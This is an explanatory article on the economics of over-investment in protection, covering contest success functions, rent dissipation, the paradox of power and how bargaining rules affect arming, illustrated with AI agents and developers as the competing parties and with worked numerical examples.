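# Over-investment in defence and security by AI agents and developers

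## What counts as over-investment in protection

Over-investment in protection means putting more into defence or security than some standard allows. Economists of conflict study how people, firms and states choose between making wealth and fighting over it. AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little human supervision, now face the same choice. Suppose two agents act for different owners, and each has a budget. Each can put money into a joint project that pays off for both, or into protecting itself in case they later dispute how to divide the proceeds. Money spent on protection adds nothing to the project but leaves the agent better placed if talks fail.

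*Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which two people each divided an endowment between a joint fund and a private protection fund, then bargained over the joint fund. If they could not agree, a random draw gave all of it to one of them, with better odds for the player who had more protection. The players in such a game could also be AI agents.

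AI agents already work where such disputes can arise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of agents, though still rare, were trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. It also points out that an agent can serve its owner faithfully and still end up in conflict, because owners' interests may diverge. The motive to arm therefore remains even when each agent behaves well.

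### The parties and what they buy

Protection spending is whatever a party puts into defence, security, weapons or its own survival instead of production. For a software agent, it could be computing time used to audit a counterpart's messages or collect evidence for an arbitrator. For the firm that deploys the agent, it is mostly lawyers and lobbyists. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, include both long-lived assets, such as think-tanks and permanent staff, and the running cost of hiring people for one dispute. An AI developer pays to guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and may lobby over the rules for its industry. States buy arms. The United States spent 916 billion dollars on its military in 2023, and all states together spent over 2 trillion, about 2.3 per cent of world output.

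Protection can cost both sides money and leave neither ahead. Clarke and Sopher cite research on labour arbitration in New Jersey, where unions and employers both ended up hiring lawyers even though the procedure did not require them. Hiring lawyers did not raise either side's payoff.

### Contests and the ratio formula

The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In a lawsuit over a patent or a war over a province, that outcome is often winner-take-all, meaning one party gets the whole prize and the others get nothing. The parties may still reach a compromise, but they all bargain knowing what will happen if they don't.

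In a contest, parties spend unrecoverable resources to raise their chance of winning a prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* formally defines a contest by its contenders, the actions open to them, the cost of each action, the prize, and a rule that turns everyone's actions into chances of winning. Economists call that rule the contest success function. Skaperdas and Vaidya stress how much it differs from an ordinary production function. Each party's effort in a contest cancels part of its rival's, whereas workers' efforts in a factory add together.

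The most common version is the ratio form. If party 1 spends x1 and party 2 spends x2, party 1's chance of winning is

p1 = x1 / (x1 + x2)

Clarke and Sopher explain the contest as a raffle. Each unit of spending buys one ticket, and a single randomly drawn ticket wins. A party with 30 tickets against a rival's 10 has a three in four chance of winning. If neither party buys a ticket, the usual convention gives each a one in two chance.

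Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) note in *Economics of Conflict* that only the ratio between the two amounts matters, so 300 against 100 gives the same odds as 3 against 1. They also point out that p1 can be read as a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning it. A party that cares only about its average payoff is indifferent between a 40 per cent chance of the whole prize and a certain 40 per cent of it. The results can feel very different afterwards, since one party gets nothing in the winner-take-all case.

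Economists predict what the parties will spend by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Their spending under those choices is the equilibrium level. This level need not be good for the parties, because each is only doing the best it can given what the other does.

### The simplest case, step by step

Suppose two parties compete for a prize worth V, and V stays the same whatever they spend. (In the opening example protection also drains the joint project, so the pie, meaning the amount left to divide or fight over, shrinks as the parties arm.) Both parties are risk-neutral: each values a coin toss for 100 exactly as much as a sure 50. Party 1 expects to receive the prize times its chance of winning, less its own spending, which it pays whether it wins or loses:

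payoff of party 1 = V · x1 / (x1 + x2) − x1

Party 1 controls only x1. One more unit of spending costs 1, and it brings in V times the resulting rise in the chance of winning. Differentiating the ratio formula gives that rise as x2 / (x1 + x2)². Party 1 does best to keep spending until the gain from another unit has fallen to its cost:

V · x2 / (x1 + x2)² = 1

Rearranging gives party 1's best reply to any positive amount that party 2 might spend, up to V:

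x1 = √(V · x2) − x2

Party 2 faces the same problem with x1 and x2 swapped, so in equilibrium V · x1 / (x1 + x2)² must also equal 1. The two conditions have the same denominator, so both can hold only if x1 = x2. If x is this common amount, then V · x = (2x)², so x = V/4.

Each party spends a quarter of the prize V, so together they use up half of it. The economic literature calls this waste rent dissipation. Each party wins half the time, so its expected payoff is V/2 − V/4 = V/4. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically equivalent contests*, give the same result but warn that it depends heavily on risk neutrality. Without that assumption, the parties may spend different amounts, and the contest may have several equilibria.

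With V = 100, each party spends 25 and expects a net 25. If its rival stayed at 25, a party would expect less if it cut its spending to 20 (about 24.4) or raised it to 30 (about 24.5).

If both parties had spent nothing, each would have expected 50. But if the rival spends nothing, a party that spends 1 wins for certain and nets 99. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, concluded that mutual disarmament can never be an equilibrium under the ratio form. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that a binding agreement to share the prize without arming would make both parties better off, but their model has no authority that could enforce one.

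### Three yardsticks

Is 25 too much? The answer depends on the comparison.

The two payoffs sum to 100 − x1 − x2, since one party or the other always gets the prize. Any spending lowers this total, so the efficient level of spending, which maximises the parties' combined payoff, is 0. A party that spends 25 therefore over-invests by 25.

The same 25 is exactly the equilibrium level, because neither party could do better by changing its own spending while its rival spent 25. Overspending, in the strict sense, means spending more than this, as people in contest experiments usually do.

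Real rivals often do not spend the equilibrium amount, and then a party may want to know its best reply to what they actually spend. The formula for the best reply gives these figures for a prize of 100:

| Rival spends | Best reply | Excess if the party spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 64 | 16 | 9 |
| 81 | 9 | 16 |

The best reply to a rival that spends little is less than 25, because a small outlay already secures good odds. The best reply to a rival that spends very heavily is also less than 25, because each extra unit of spending then improves the odds so little. The best reply peaks at 25, so a party that spends 40 on this prize cannot justify the figure by any belief about what its rival will do. Either it has miscalculated or it wants something besides the expected prize money. It may care about its relative payoff (its result measured against its rival's),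 or it may place a survival bonus (extra value) on not being eliminated.

These comparisons can give different answers in practice as well as in theory. In the version of Clarke and Sopher's game that uses the ratio form and gives each player five units, the efficient allocation to protection is zero and the risk-neutral equilibrium is three. A player who puts in three units has wasted all three by the efficiency standard but made no mistake by the equilibrium standard. Saying that such players "over-invest" therefore means little unless the standard is named. The remedies also differ. Better advice can help a party that spends more than its best reply, but two parties spending 25 each are already calculating correctly, and only a change in the rules or an enforceable agreement would reduce their spending.

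The figure of 25 is also specific to this contest. Corchón gives a formula for n identical parties, and in the ratio case each spends (n − 1)V/n². Four parties competing for 100 spend 18.75 each, which is less than each of two parties would spend, but their total is 75. Equilibrium spending also depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in spending raises the chance of winning. Economists model it by raising each party's spending to a power m before computing the ratio. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that equilibrium spending rises in proportion to m, for values of m up to 1. With m at one half, two parties spend 12.5 each, so a party that spent 25 would be spending twice the equilibrium amount.

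Hirshleifer went further and replaced the ratio with a formula that depends only on the difference between the two amounts. A party that spends nothing then still has some chance of success. He thought this suited conflicts with places of refuge, poor information and tired victors. In his numerical example the prize is again 100, and with a fairly low sensitivity to the difference, both parties spend nothing in equilibrium. Against a rival who spends 25, a party that stays unarmed expects about 27, while one that matches the rival expects 25. Spending 25 is excessive here by all three yardsticks. An accusation of overspending thus depends on an assumption about how spending affects the chance of victory, which is hard to check for real conflicts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions when they wrote.

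### Protection that prevents a real loss

The efficient level of protection is zero in the basic model because protection there only moves the prize from one party to the other. Much of what people call security instead reduces the risk of losses to both parties. Suppose a server fault has a 30 per cent chance of destroying project records worth 50 to the two agents, an expected loss of 15. A backup that costs 10 and removes the risk leaves the agents 5 better off together, so they should buy it even if they trust each other completely.

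Skaperdas and Vaidya similarly reserve the term "pure conflict" for cases in which the parties' efforts work against each other and bring no benefit to third parties. A sports match doesn't qualify, because the crowd enjoys the players' effort, and neither does a competition for promotion in which the employees' extra work is useful to the firm. Corchón makes a similar distinction and argues that a planner who cared about general welfare would stop many of the contests that produce nothing valuable, such as a fight for monopoly rights, but might subsidise a contest in research and development.

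Spending on protection is wasteful for a group if all its members could cut it together without changing the result, even if it is sensible for each member. One way to check is to imagine every party halving its protection. Under the ratio form, where the odds depend only on relative spending, two rivals who each go from 25 to 12.5 keep the same odds and save 25 between them. But if the agents halve their spending on backups, they lose more records.

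Whether a loss is real depends on who belongs to the group. If one agent in a pair steals from the other, the money stays within the pair, but theft by an outsider is a loss to the pair, even though the thief gains. Similarly, an AI developer that guards its model weights may preserve its lead over a competitor and may also keep a dangerous system away from criminals, but the second benefit is counted only if the group includes the criminals' potential victims.

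The other complication is that a single purchase often does both jobs. Skaperdas and Vaidya grant that litigation can help uncover the truth, and that the internet and computers have roots in military research. But they question the military example, because the money spent on weapons research in the hope of uncertain civilian benefits could fund civilian research directly. This is a fair objection to counting every by-product in protection's favour, but it does not apply to the backup, which the agents buy specifically to prevent a loss. If an agent spends 10 on that backup and 15 on better odds in a dispute, its efficient level of spending is 10 and the other 15 is waste.

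## How a winner-take-all contest makes protection pay

The basic contest has a fixed prize, but an army or a legal team usually comes out of the same budget as productive work, so spending more on protection leaves less to win. Economists model this by giving each party a stock of resources to divide between producing and preparing to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the idea to work by Haavelmo in 1954, which had almost no influence until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took up the subject decades later. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) describes a world without a ruler, where each contestant divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting to gain or keep them.

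### The production-or-protection model

Suppose two parties have total resources R, including anything they gain by working together. Party 1 puts x1 into protection and party 2 puts in x2. Everything else goes into the pie. The parties may settle instead of fighting, but suppose for now that they fight and the winner takes the whole pie, with odds given by the ratio formula:

payoff of party 1 = x1 / (x1 + x2) · (R − x1 − x2)

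Party 1 pays no separate bill for its protection, because the cost appears as a smaller pie. Multiplying out the brackets gives

payoff of party 1 = R · x1 / (x1 + x2) − x1

This is the payoff from the fixed-prize contest with R in place of V, so the earlier derivation applies. Party 1's best reply is √(R · x2) − x2, and in equilibrium each party spends R/4. Protection uses up half of all resources, and each party expects R/4 from what remains, compared with R/2 if neither spent on protection.

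A party can gain by spending more on protection because it bears only part of the resulting loss. Suppose R = 100 and both parties spend 10 on protection, which leaves a pie of 80. If party 1 moves one more unit from production to protection, its chance of winning rises by about 2.5 percentage points, which is worth about 2 units. The pie shrinks by 1, but each party had an even chance of winning that unit, so each expects to lose only 0.5. When both spend 25, the pie is 50 and an extra unit raises the chance of winning by only about 1 percentage point. That is worth about 0.5 units, the same as the expected loss, so neither party has a reason to spend more.

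### A game with eleven units

The game that Clarke and Sopher tested in the laboratory gives each of two players 5 units and adds 1 unit of gains from trade, so R is 11. The formula puts equilibrium spending at 2.75 each. Their players could only choose whole numbers, however, and the nearest whole number is 3. If the rival spends 3, a player's options are:

| Own spending | Chance of winning | Pie | Expected payoff |
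|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 40% | 6 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 50% | 5 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 57% | 4 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 63% | 3 | 1.88 |

Spending 3 is the best reply to 3, so two players who each spend 3 are in equilibrium. They would also reach this point from complete disarmament. Against a rival who spends nothing, a player does best to spend 1, which raises its expected payoff from 5.5 to 10. The best reply to 1 is 2, and the best reply to 2 is 3, though spending 3 is only slightly better than matching the rival at 2 (3.6 instead of 3.5). Even against a rival who spends 4 or 5, a player gains nothing by going above 3, because the pie is already so small.

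Each player therefore expects 2.5 units, compared with 5.5 if neither had bought protection. The players would also have done better by never meeting, since each began with 5 units. Clarke and Sopher acknowledge this and note that their experiment did not let anyone stay out. In the continuous version of the model, each party would expect to get its 5 units back only if the gains from trade reached 10 units, the sum of the two endowments. Garfinkel and Skaperdas likewise point out that parties may rationally refuse a productive exchange if it exposes their property to seizure.

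### Decisiveness

With decisiveness m, the chance of winning becomes

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

A party that outspends its rival three to one wins 63 per cent of the time when m is 0.5, 75 per cent when m is 1 and 99 per cent when m is 4. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe an interpretation of m in which luck multiplies each side's force by a random factor and the larger result wins. A higher m then means less luck. A court whose rulings closely follow the quality of the legal work has a higher m than one whose rulings depend mostly on which judge gets the case.

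To find the new equilibrium, compare percentages. One more unit of protection raises party 1's chance of winning by a proportion m(1 − p1)/x1. It also reduces the pie by a proportion 1/(R − x1 − x2). Party 1 does best where these are equal:

x1 = m · (1 − p1) · (R − x1 − x2)

As x1 rises, the right-hand side falls, so there is only one best reply to any positive amount the rival spends. Party 2 has the same condition with the labels swapped. The two can hold together only if the parties spend the same amount, which means p1 = 1/2. Solving for x1 gives

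x1 = m · R / (2(1 + m))

Together, the two parties therefore waste a share m/(1 + m) of all resources, which is 33 per cent when m is one half, 50 per cent when m is 1 and 80 per cent when m is 4. In the eleven-unit game with m at 4, each party would spend 4.4 units if it could use fractions of a unit, and would expect to end up with only 1.1.

*Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compared this kind of model with the fixed-prize contest. In the fixed-prize contest, two parties use up m/2 of the prize, whereas in the production model spending rises by less and less as m grows. When m is one half, the production model wastes 33 per cent and the fixed-prize contest 25. This agrees with *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997), which found that the conflict model tends to involve relatively more spending where the two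 can be compared. But in the simple version here, waste is equal at m = 1, and above that the fixed-prize contest wastes more. Under the fixed-prize formula, the parties spend the entire prize at m = 2. Beyond 2 they would spend more than the prize is worth, so the formula no longer describes an equilibrium. The production model avoids this problem because the parties' spending shrinks the prize, which weakens their motive to spend more.

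According to Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, such a world can last only if decisiveness is low enough and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. The two conditions are connected because income falls as decisiveness, m, rises. Suppose the parties in the eleven-unit game divide the pie in proportion to their protection, and each needs 2 units to survive. Each receives 11/(2(1 + m)), which falls below 2 once m exceeds 1.75. If one party takes everything, the loser falls below the minimum at any m.

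### More than two parties

For n identical parties, the same reasoning gives the share of resources that protection uses up:

waste = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1))

| Decisiveness m | 2 parties | 4 parties | 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 92% | 97% |

These percentages are calculated from the model for risk-neutral parties, not measured in any real conflict. Waste grows with n because a party with many rivals has only a small chance of winning the pie. When one of ten equal parties moves a unit into protection, it bears an expected loss of a tenth of a unit, and the other nine bear the rest.

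An extra party need not make the others much poorer, since it may bring resources of its own. Hausken stresses this difference between the production model and a contest for a fixed prize. More competitors make each party arm more heavily in the production model, but less heavily when the prize is fixed. Suppose each party brings 5 units, m is 1 and there are no gains from trade. With two parties, each spends 2.5 on arms and expects to end up with 2.5. With ten, each spends 4.5 and expects 0.5. If the parties compete instead for a fixed prize of 10, two again spend and expect 2.5 each, but ten spend only 0.9 each and expect 0.1.

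Hausken also considered parties that belong to groups, such as employees of rival firms. The groups fight each other for a share of the total, and then the members of each group fight among themselves for a share of what it wins. With two groups of ten competing for a fixed prize, each member puts 180 times as much into the internal fight as into the external one, because members leave the external fight to their colleagues. In the production model, each member puts nearly equal amounts into the two fights.

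Waste of 90 per cent may seem implausible, and Tullock asked why lobbyists spend so little compared with the value of the favours they seek. Economists call this the Tullock paradox. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) offers one explanation. If each extra unit won is worth less to a party than the one before, a large fixed prize attracts less effort relative to its size than a small one does. For example, if the value of winnings grows with their square root and the cost of effort grows linearly, making the prize a hundred times as large reduces the wasted share to a tenth of what it was.

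This explanation does not apply to the production model when the parties share the output. A party in that model has no separate cost to weigh against its winnings, so it wants the largest share it can get, however little it values the last unit. Low spending on lobbying is therefore weak evidence that rivals who must choose between production and protection will also spend little on protection.

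### The logit form and the all-pay auction

The difference formula that Hirshleifer proposed in 1989 is also called the logit form:

p1 = e^(k·x1) / (e^(k·x1) + e^(k·x2))

In the logit form, k measures how much each unit of lead matters. With k = 1, the value in Clarke and Sopher's game, a lead of one unit gives a 73 per cent chance of winning at any level of spending. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, the same lead gives 67 per cent when spending is 2 against 1, but only 56 per cent when it is 5 against 4. The motive to get ahead therefore stays strong under the logit form even when both parties have spent heavily.

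In the eleven-unit game, this raises equilibrium spending from 3 to 4 units each. If the rival spends 4, a player does best by also spending 4, with an expected payoff of 1.50 units, compared with 1.08 from spending 3 and 1.46 from spending 5. Together, the players spend 8 of their 11 units.

Under the logit form, doubling the parties' wealth would leave them no better off, provided they can spend fractions of a unit and their budgets are large enough. One more unit of protection raises the chance of winning by a proportion k(1 − p1). Setting this equal to the proportional loss of pie, with both parties spending the same amount, gives a pie of 2/k, which does not depend on R. All resources above 2/k therefore go into protection.

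If R is 2/k or less, neither party spends anything, as in Hirshleifer's own example. When R is 11 units, k must be about 0.18 or less for this to happen, so a one-unit lead raises a party's chance of winning from 50 per cent to at most about 54.5 per cent.

Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, analysed the fixed-prize version when the parties value the prize differently. Both may stay unarmed if the prize is worth little to them relative to the role of luck. A party that values it far more than its rival may arm alone, while the rival submits. A smaller gap can lead to what Ewerhart calls insurgency, in which the stronger party commits a fixed amount and the weaker one usually spends nothing but occasionally attacks with more than the stronger party has committed. Ewerhart calls the remaining cases war, in which both parties vary their spending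 at random.

Without luck, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the higher spender wins for certain and both parties lose what they spent. Hirshleifer notes that the power-ratio formula approaches this limit as m grows, and Ewerhart obtains the same limit from the difference formula. In the eleven-unit game, a player who spends 4 against a rival's 3 takes all 4 remaining units, instead of the 2.5 they could expect if both spent 3. But the rival can then spend 5. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both spend all 5 of their units. They then fight over the single unit of gains from trade, and each can expect 0.5.

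The names of these formulas can mislead. Gordon Tullock's 1980 function is the power-ratio form with m, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya also use his name for the ratio form. Hirshleifer presents the difference form as an alternative that earlier writers had ignored. Yet Clarke and Sopher write that people often call the difference form the Tullock function. A "Tullock function" can therefore give an equilibrium of 3 units or 4 in the same game, and readers can tell which function a paper means only by looking at its formula.

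### The paradox of power

The parties have had equal resources so far. When one is richer, Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power*, the poorer one often gains ground rather than falling further behind, because it has good reason to put a larger proportion of its resources into fighting. Clarke and Sopher give Vietnam's success against the United States as an example. Hirshleifer thought this also helped to explain why politics redistributes income from rich to poor.

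In a version of their game with unequal endowments, one player starts with 7 units and the other with 3. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, both still spend 3 in equilibrium. The poorer player produces nothing, while the richer one puts its remaining 4 units into the pie, and each has an even chance of winning all of it. Each expects 2.5, so the contest removes the richer player's entire advantage. This happens because party 1's best reply depends on R and on its rival's spending, but not on who owned the resources to begin with. Wealth affects the outcome only if a party has fewer units than it wants to spend on protection.

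A party may do well even then. Suppose the endowments are 9 and 1, with the same unit of gains from trade. The poorer party can spend only 1, and the richer party's best reply is to spend about 2.3. The poorer party then wins 30 per cent of the time and can expect to end up with 2.3 units on average, more than twice its endowment.

The paradox fails when decisiveness is high enough. In the game with 7 and 3 units, the continuous model gives these results:

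| Decisiveness m | Poorer party spends | Richer party spends | Poorer party expects | Richer party expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.97 | 0.99 | 3.04 |

The richer party began with 2.3 times as much as the poorer one. At m = 2 it expects to end with only 1.4 times as much, so the gap still narrows. At m = 4 it expects 3.1 times as much, because small differences in spending now have large effects on the odds and the poorer party, which has already put everything into protection, cannot spend more. The logit form with k = 1 also favours the richer party, which spends 4 while the poorer party spends 3, and expects 2.92 while the poorer party expects 1.08.

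Differences in productivity can have a similar effect to differences in wealth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that a party's share can fall as its productivity rises, because the more productive party gives up more output for each unit of protection. Suppose two parties have 6 units of resources each, and one produces one unit of output per unit of resources while the other produces four. With m at 1, the less productive party puts 5 units into protection and the more productive one puts in 2.5. The more productive party makes 14 of the 15 units of output, but the less productive party wins the contest two times in three.

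### When fiercer competition lowers waste

In the power-ratio model, higher decisiveness always raises waste. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, found a contest over a fixed prize in which this stops being true. They use the word suppression for cases where extra effort by the party that is ahead makes further effort by the other party less effective. Strong patents can do this in a research race, because they keep the leader's discoveries out of its rival's hands. If those discoveries leak, however, extra research by the leader may help the rival's work, and Sorokin and Matros call this empowerment. The power-ratio formula always produces suppression, whatever the value of m, so they replaced it with one that allows both:

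p1 = 1/2 + (x1 − x2) · (c − b(x1 + x2) + a · x1 · x2)

Here c is the return to the first bit of effort, b is how quickly returns fall, and a is the strength of suppression, with negative values meaning empowerment. In a simple example, the prize is worth 1, each unit of effort costs 0.5, and b and c are both 1. With a at 0, each party chooses an effort of 0.25, and their combined cost is a quarter of the prize. As a rises to 2, a lead becomes more valuable, so effort doubles to 0.5 and the combined cost reaches half the prize. Above 2, no single level of effort is an equilibrium, and the parties have to randomise. With a at 4, each can choose between an effort of 0 and one of 0.5 with equal probability, which brings average effort back to 0.25 and the average combined cost back to a quarter of the prize.

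An all-or-nothing fight can still be very wasteful despite this result. Sorokin and Matros say the all-pay auction is the better model of extreme suppression, and in the eleven-unit game the all-pay rule wastes almost everything. Their result also concerns average spending, but when both coins come up high, the parties spend as much as they would at the peak.

Fighting a contest in stages can also limit waste. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied fixed-prize contests in which two parties fight a series of battles and spend separately on each. An early win discourages both sides from spending, because the party behind has little hope of catching up and the party ahead can win without spending much.

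Deng and colleagues' formulas give the spending in a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, using the ratio formula in each battle. Both parties spend about 16 on the first battle. The loser then spends less than 5 on the second, and the winner spends 14. If the first battle's loser wins the second, both spend 25 on a decider. Expected total spending is 64, more than the 50 they would spend on a single battle. But Deng and colleagues show that adding more battles to a best-of series never brings the total close to the full prize. The same is true of a tug-of-war, in which a party has to get a set number of wins ahead, even if that number is very large.

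Waste rises if a party can easily lose its lead. Suppose the prize of 100 goes to the first party to win two battles in a row. A party that has just lost can now take the lead by winning the next battle, so it spends about 10.5 instead of less than 5. Expected total spending rises to 68. As the required run of wins gets longer, the total approaches the full prize. Deng and colleagues find the same when changing conditions keep giving challengers a chance to displace the leader, as in competition over emerging technologies.

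## Why the chance to bargain does not end the spending

The discussion so far has assumed that the parties fight, but many disputes end in an agreement. Rivals who expect to settle still have a reason to spend on protection. A party won't accept less in talks than it could expect from a fight, so its protection affects the terms even if it never has to use it.

### How protection sets the terms

Suppose two parties have already bought their protection and 8 units remain to be divided. Party 1 would win a fight three times in four, so it expects 6 units from fighting and Party 2 expects 2. If fighting uses up no further resources and both are risk-neutral, neither will accept less than it expects from fighting. The only division both will accept is therefore 6 and 2, which gives each party a share equal to its chance of winning.

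Parties that foresee such a settlement will arm for it. Party 1's payoff from settling is its share, x1 / (x1 + x2), times the pie, R − x1 − x2. It would expect the same payoff from fighting, so its best reply is also the same, and both parties again spend R/4, or 2.75 units each in the eleven-unit game. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, find the same equivalence in a model where part of each party's output is safe from seizure. Economists call the result armed peace, in which nobody fights but the parties still use up half of their resources.

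Standard bargaining theory takes the disagreement outcome as given, but here the parties' own choices determine it. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, stress that arming improves a party's position if talks fail but also leaves less to divide if they succeed.

### When fighting destroys part of the pie

Settlement does reduce spending if a fight would be destructive. Suppose a fight destroys a fraction d of the pie. By settling, the parties save that fraction, and suppose they share the saving equally. Party 1 then gets what it would have expected from a fight plus half of the saving:

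payoff of party 1 = ((1 − d) · p1 + d/2) · (R − x1 − x2)

When both parties spend x, one more unit of protection raises p1 by 1/(4x). It also shrinks the pie by one unit, of which party 1 would have received half. Party 1 stops spending where the gain equals the loss:

(1 − d) · (R − 2x) / (4x) = 1/2

Solving for x gives

x = (1 − d)R / (2(2 − d))

With R = 11, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the pie that a fight destroys | Each party spends | Each party receives | Waste |
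|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 50% |
| 25% | 2.36 | 3.14 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.83 | 3.67 | 33% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 4.40 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 5.00 | 9% |

These are calculations from the model, not measurements. Spending falls because each party receives half of what is saved by avoiding a fight, however much it has spent, so spending on protection affects only how the rest is divided. Spending reaches zero only when a fight would destroy everything.

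Parties that are certain to fight don't cut back in this way. They spend 2.75 units at any d below 1, because destruction reduces the gain from better odds and the loss from a smaller pie in the same proportion. The prospect of a more destructive fight therefore reduces spending only if the parties expect to avoid the fight.

With decisiveness m, the same steps give the earlier formula with m(1 − d) in place of m, where d is the share of the pie that a fight would destroy. If m is 2 and a fight would destroy half of the pie, each party spends 2.75, the same as when m is 1 and a fight would destroy nothing. The formula assumes that d is fixed, but heavier arms may make a fight more destructive, a possibility that experimenters have tested.

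### Division rules

Bargainers might follow any of several rules. One is to share the saving equally, which economists call split-the-surplus. Each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement adds. Under Nash bargaining, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs. Under equal sacrifice, both parties fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. A party's ideal payoff is usually the most it could get while leaving its rival just willing to settle.

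These rules often give the same division. If the pie is again 8 units and party 1 wins three fights in four, but a fight would now destroy half of the pie, the disagreement payoffs are 3 and 1. Split-the-surplus adds 2 to each, which gives 5 and 3, and Nash bargaining gives the same division. The ideal payoffs are 7 and 5, so this division also leaves each party 2 short of its ideal. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) notes that all symmetric rules coincide when parties are risk-neutral and can divide a fixed sum in any proportion. Switching between these rules would therefore save nothing in the eleven-unit game.

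The rules differ when moving a unit from one party to the other changes the total value. In the model Anbarci and colleagues use, two agents dispute a piece of land. Each also has its own land and some labour that it can use for farming or making guns. Both agents prefer a guaranteed share of the disputed land to a gamble on all of it, because each extra piece of land adds less to the harvest than the one before.

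Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly raises its owner's disagreement payoff, and both agents share its cost because the surplus shrinks. Under equal sacrifice, a gun lowers its owner's ideal payoff, and therefore what the owner can claim, and helps only indirectly by lowering the rival's ideal payoff. Anbarci and colleagues found that identical agents arm least under equal sacrifice and most under split-the-surplus. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, falls in between. Equal sacrifice remains best for both agents if they are fairly similar or the disputed land is important enough. When they are very different or the land matters little, no single rule is best for both.

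*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) added trade to this comparison. Two countries divide a resource, and each turns its share into a different good. Either country can produce more for its people by combining the two goods, so they trade after a settlement. A war ends trade and gives the winner the whole resource. The gain from trade compares total output after an equal division with what a single owner of the whole resource could produce. If the countries start with 5.5 units each, the model gives the following spending on arms per country.

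| | Trade raises output by 41% | Trade doubles output |
|---|---|---|
| War | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Split-the-surplus | 2.28 | 1.83 or 0 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.02 | 1.10 |
| Equal sacrifice | 1.73 | 0 |

In the first column, a country ends up with 5.33 units of output under equal sacrifice and 4.56 under split-the-surplus. Both are well above the 2.75 it would expect from war, but below the 7.78 it would have if neither country armed.

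A better bargaining rule may not hold once the guns exist, because the better-armed agent would then gain by insisting on one that gives more weight to threats. Anbarci and colleagues assume that both agents follow a rule fixed in advance, and they suggest that norms against threats may restrain such demands. They cite the Japanese constitution, which renounces the threat of force, but note that Japan created self-defence forces anyway. The forum writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, proposes ways to set the disagreement point that depend less on threats, but says that finding a satisfactory rule is still an open question.

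### When peace needs no arms

In the trade model, equal sacrifice leads to complete disarmament if trade at least doubles output. Half of the resource with trade is then worth at least as much as all of it without trade. Each country's ideal division is one that its rival would gladly accept, so arming cannot get either country a better deal.

Split-the-surplus can also support disarmament, but only if trade multiplies output by between two and four. A country with a single gun would be certain to win a war against an unarmed rival, so the rule entitles it to a large lead in the settlement. That lead requires a very uneven division, which sacrifices much of the gain from trade. Below a factor of four, the country with the gun loses more from reduced trade than it gains from its lead. Above four, output is large enough to make the lead worth having, so disarmament is no longer an equilibrium.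 Even between two and four, the countries may end up in a second equilibrium in which both arm. Under Nash bargaining they always arm, because a better disagreement payoff always brings a larger share.

Peace without arms can also mean that each party keeps what it has. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, asked when such an arrangement holds without outside enforcement. In their model, both parties decide at the same time how much to arm and whether to attack. A party that expects peace has no reason to arm, so its rival can arm a little and take everything.

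Suppose two unarmed parties each hold 5.5 units of output, all open to seizure. If one raised even a tiny force and attacked, it would win for certain and collect all 11 units less the damage. Attacking is unprofitable only if a fight destroys at least half of the total. If the parties hold 7 and 4 units, the poorer one has less to lose, and a fight must destroy at least 64 per cent to deter it. If half of each party's output is safe from seizure, the threshold for equal parties falls to a third, assuming that a fight damages safe and unsafe output alike. Garfinkel and Syropoulos conclude that unarmed peace requires wars to be destructive, property to be fairly secure and resources to be fairly even, and that it is impossible if war destroys nothing.

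These thresholds depend on the ratio formula, under which even the smallest force always defeats an unarmed party. Under the logit form, a tiny force would have only slightly better than an even chance, so a surprise attack would be less tempting. Outside protection can also replace a party's own arms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a count in which 26 of 196 countries had no army, and 7 of those 26 had a defence or friendship treaty with another country.

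### Why parties fight when settlement is cheaper

If war is destructive and nothing else changes, parties that have already armed always do better by settling than by fighting. Some still fight, partly because a settlement may last only until the next round of bargaining, whereas a victory can remove the rival for good.

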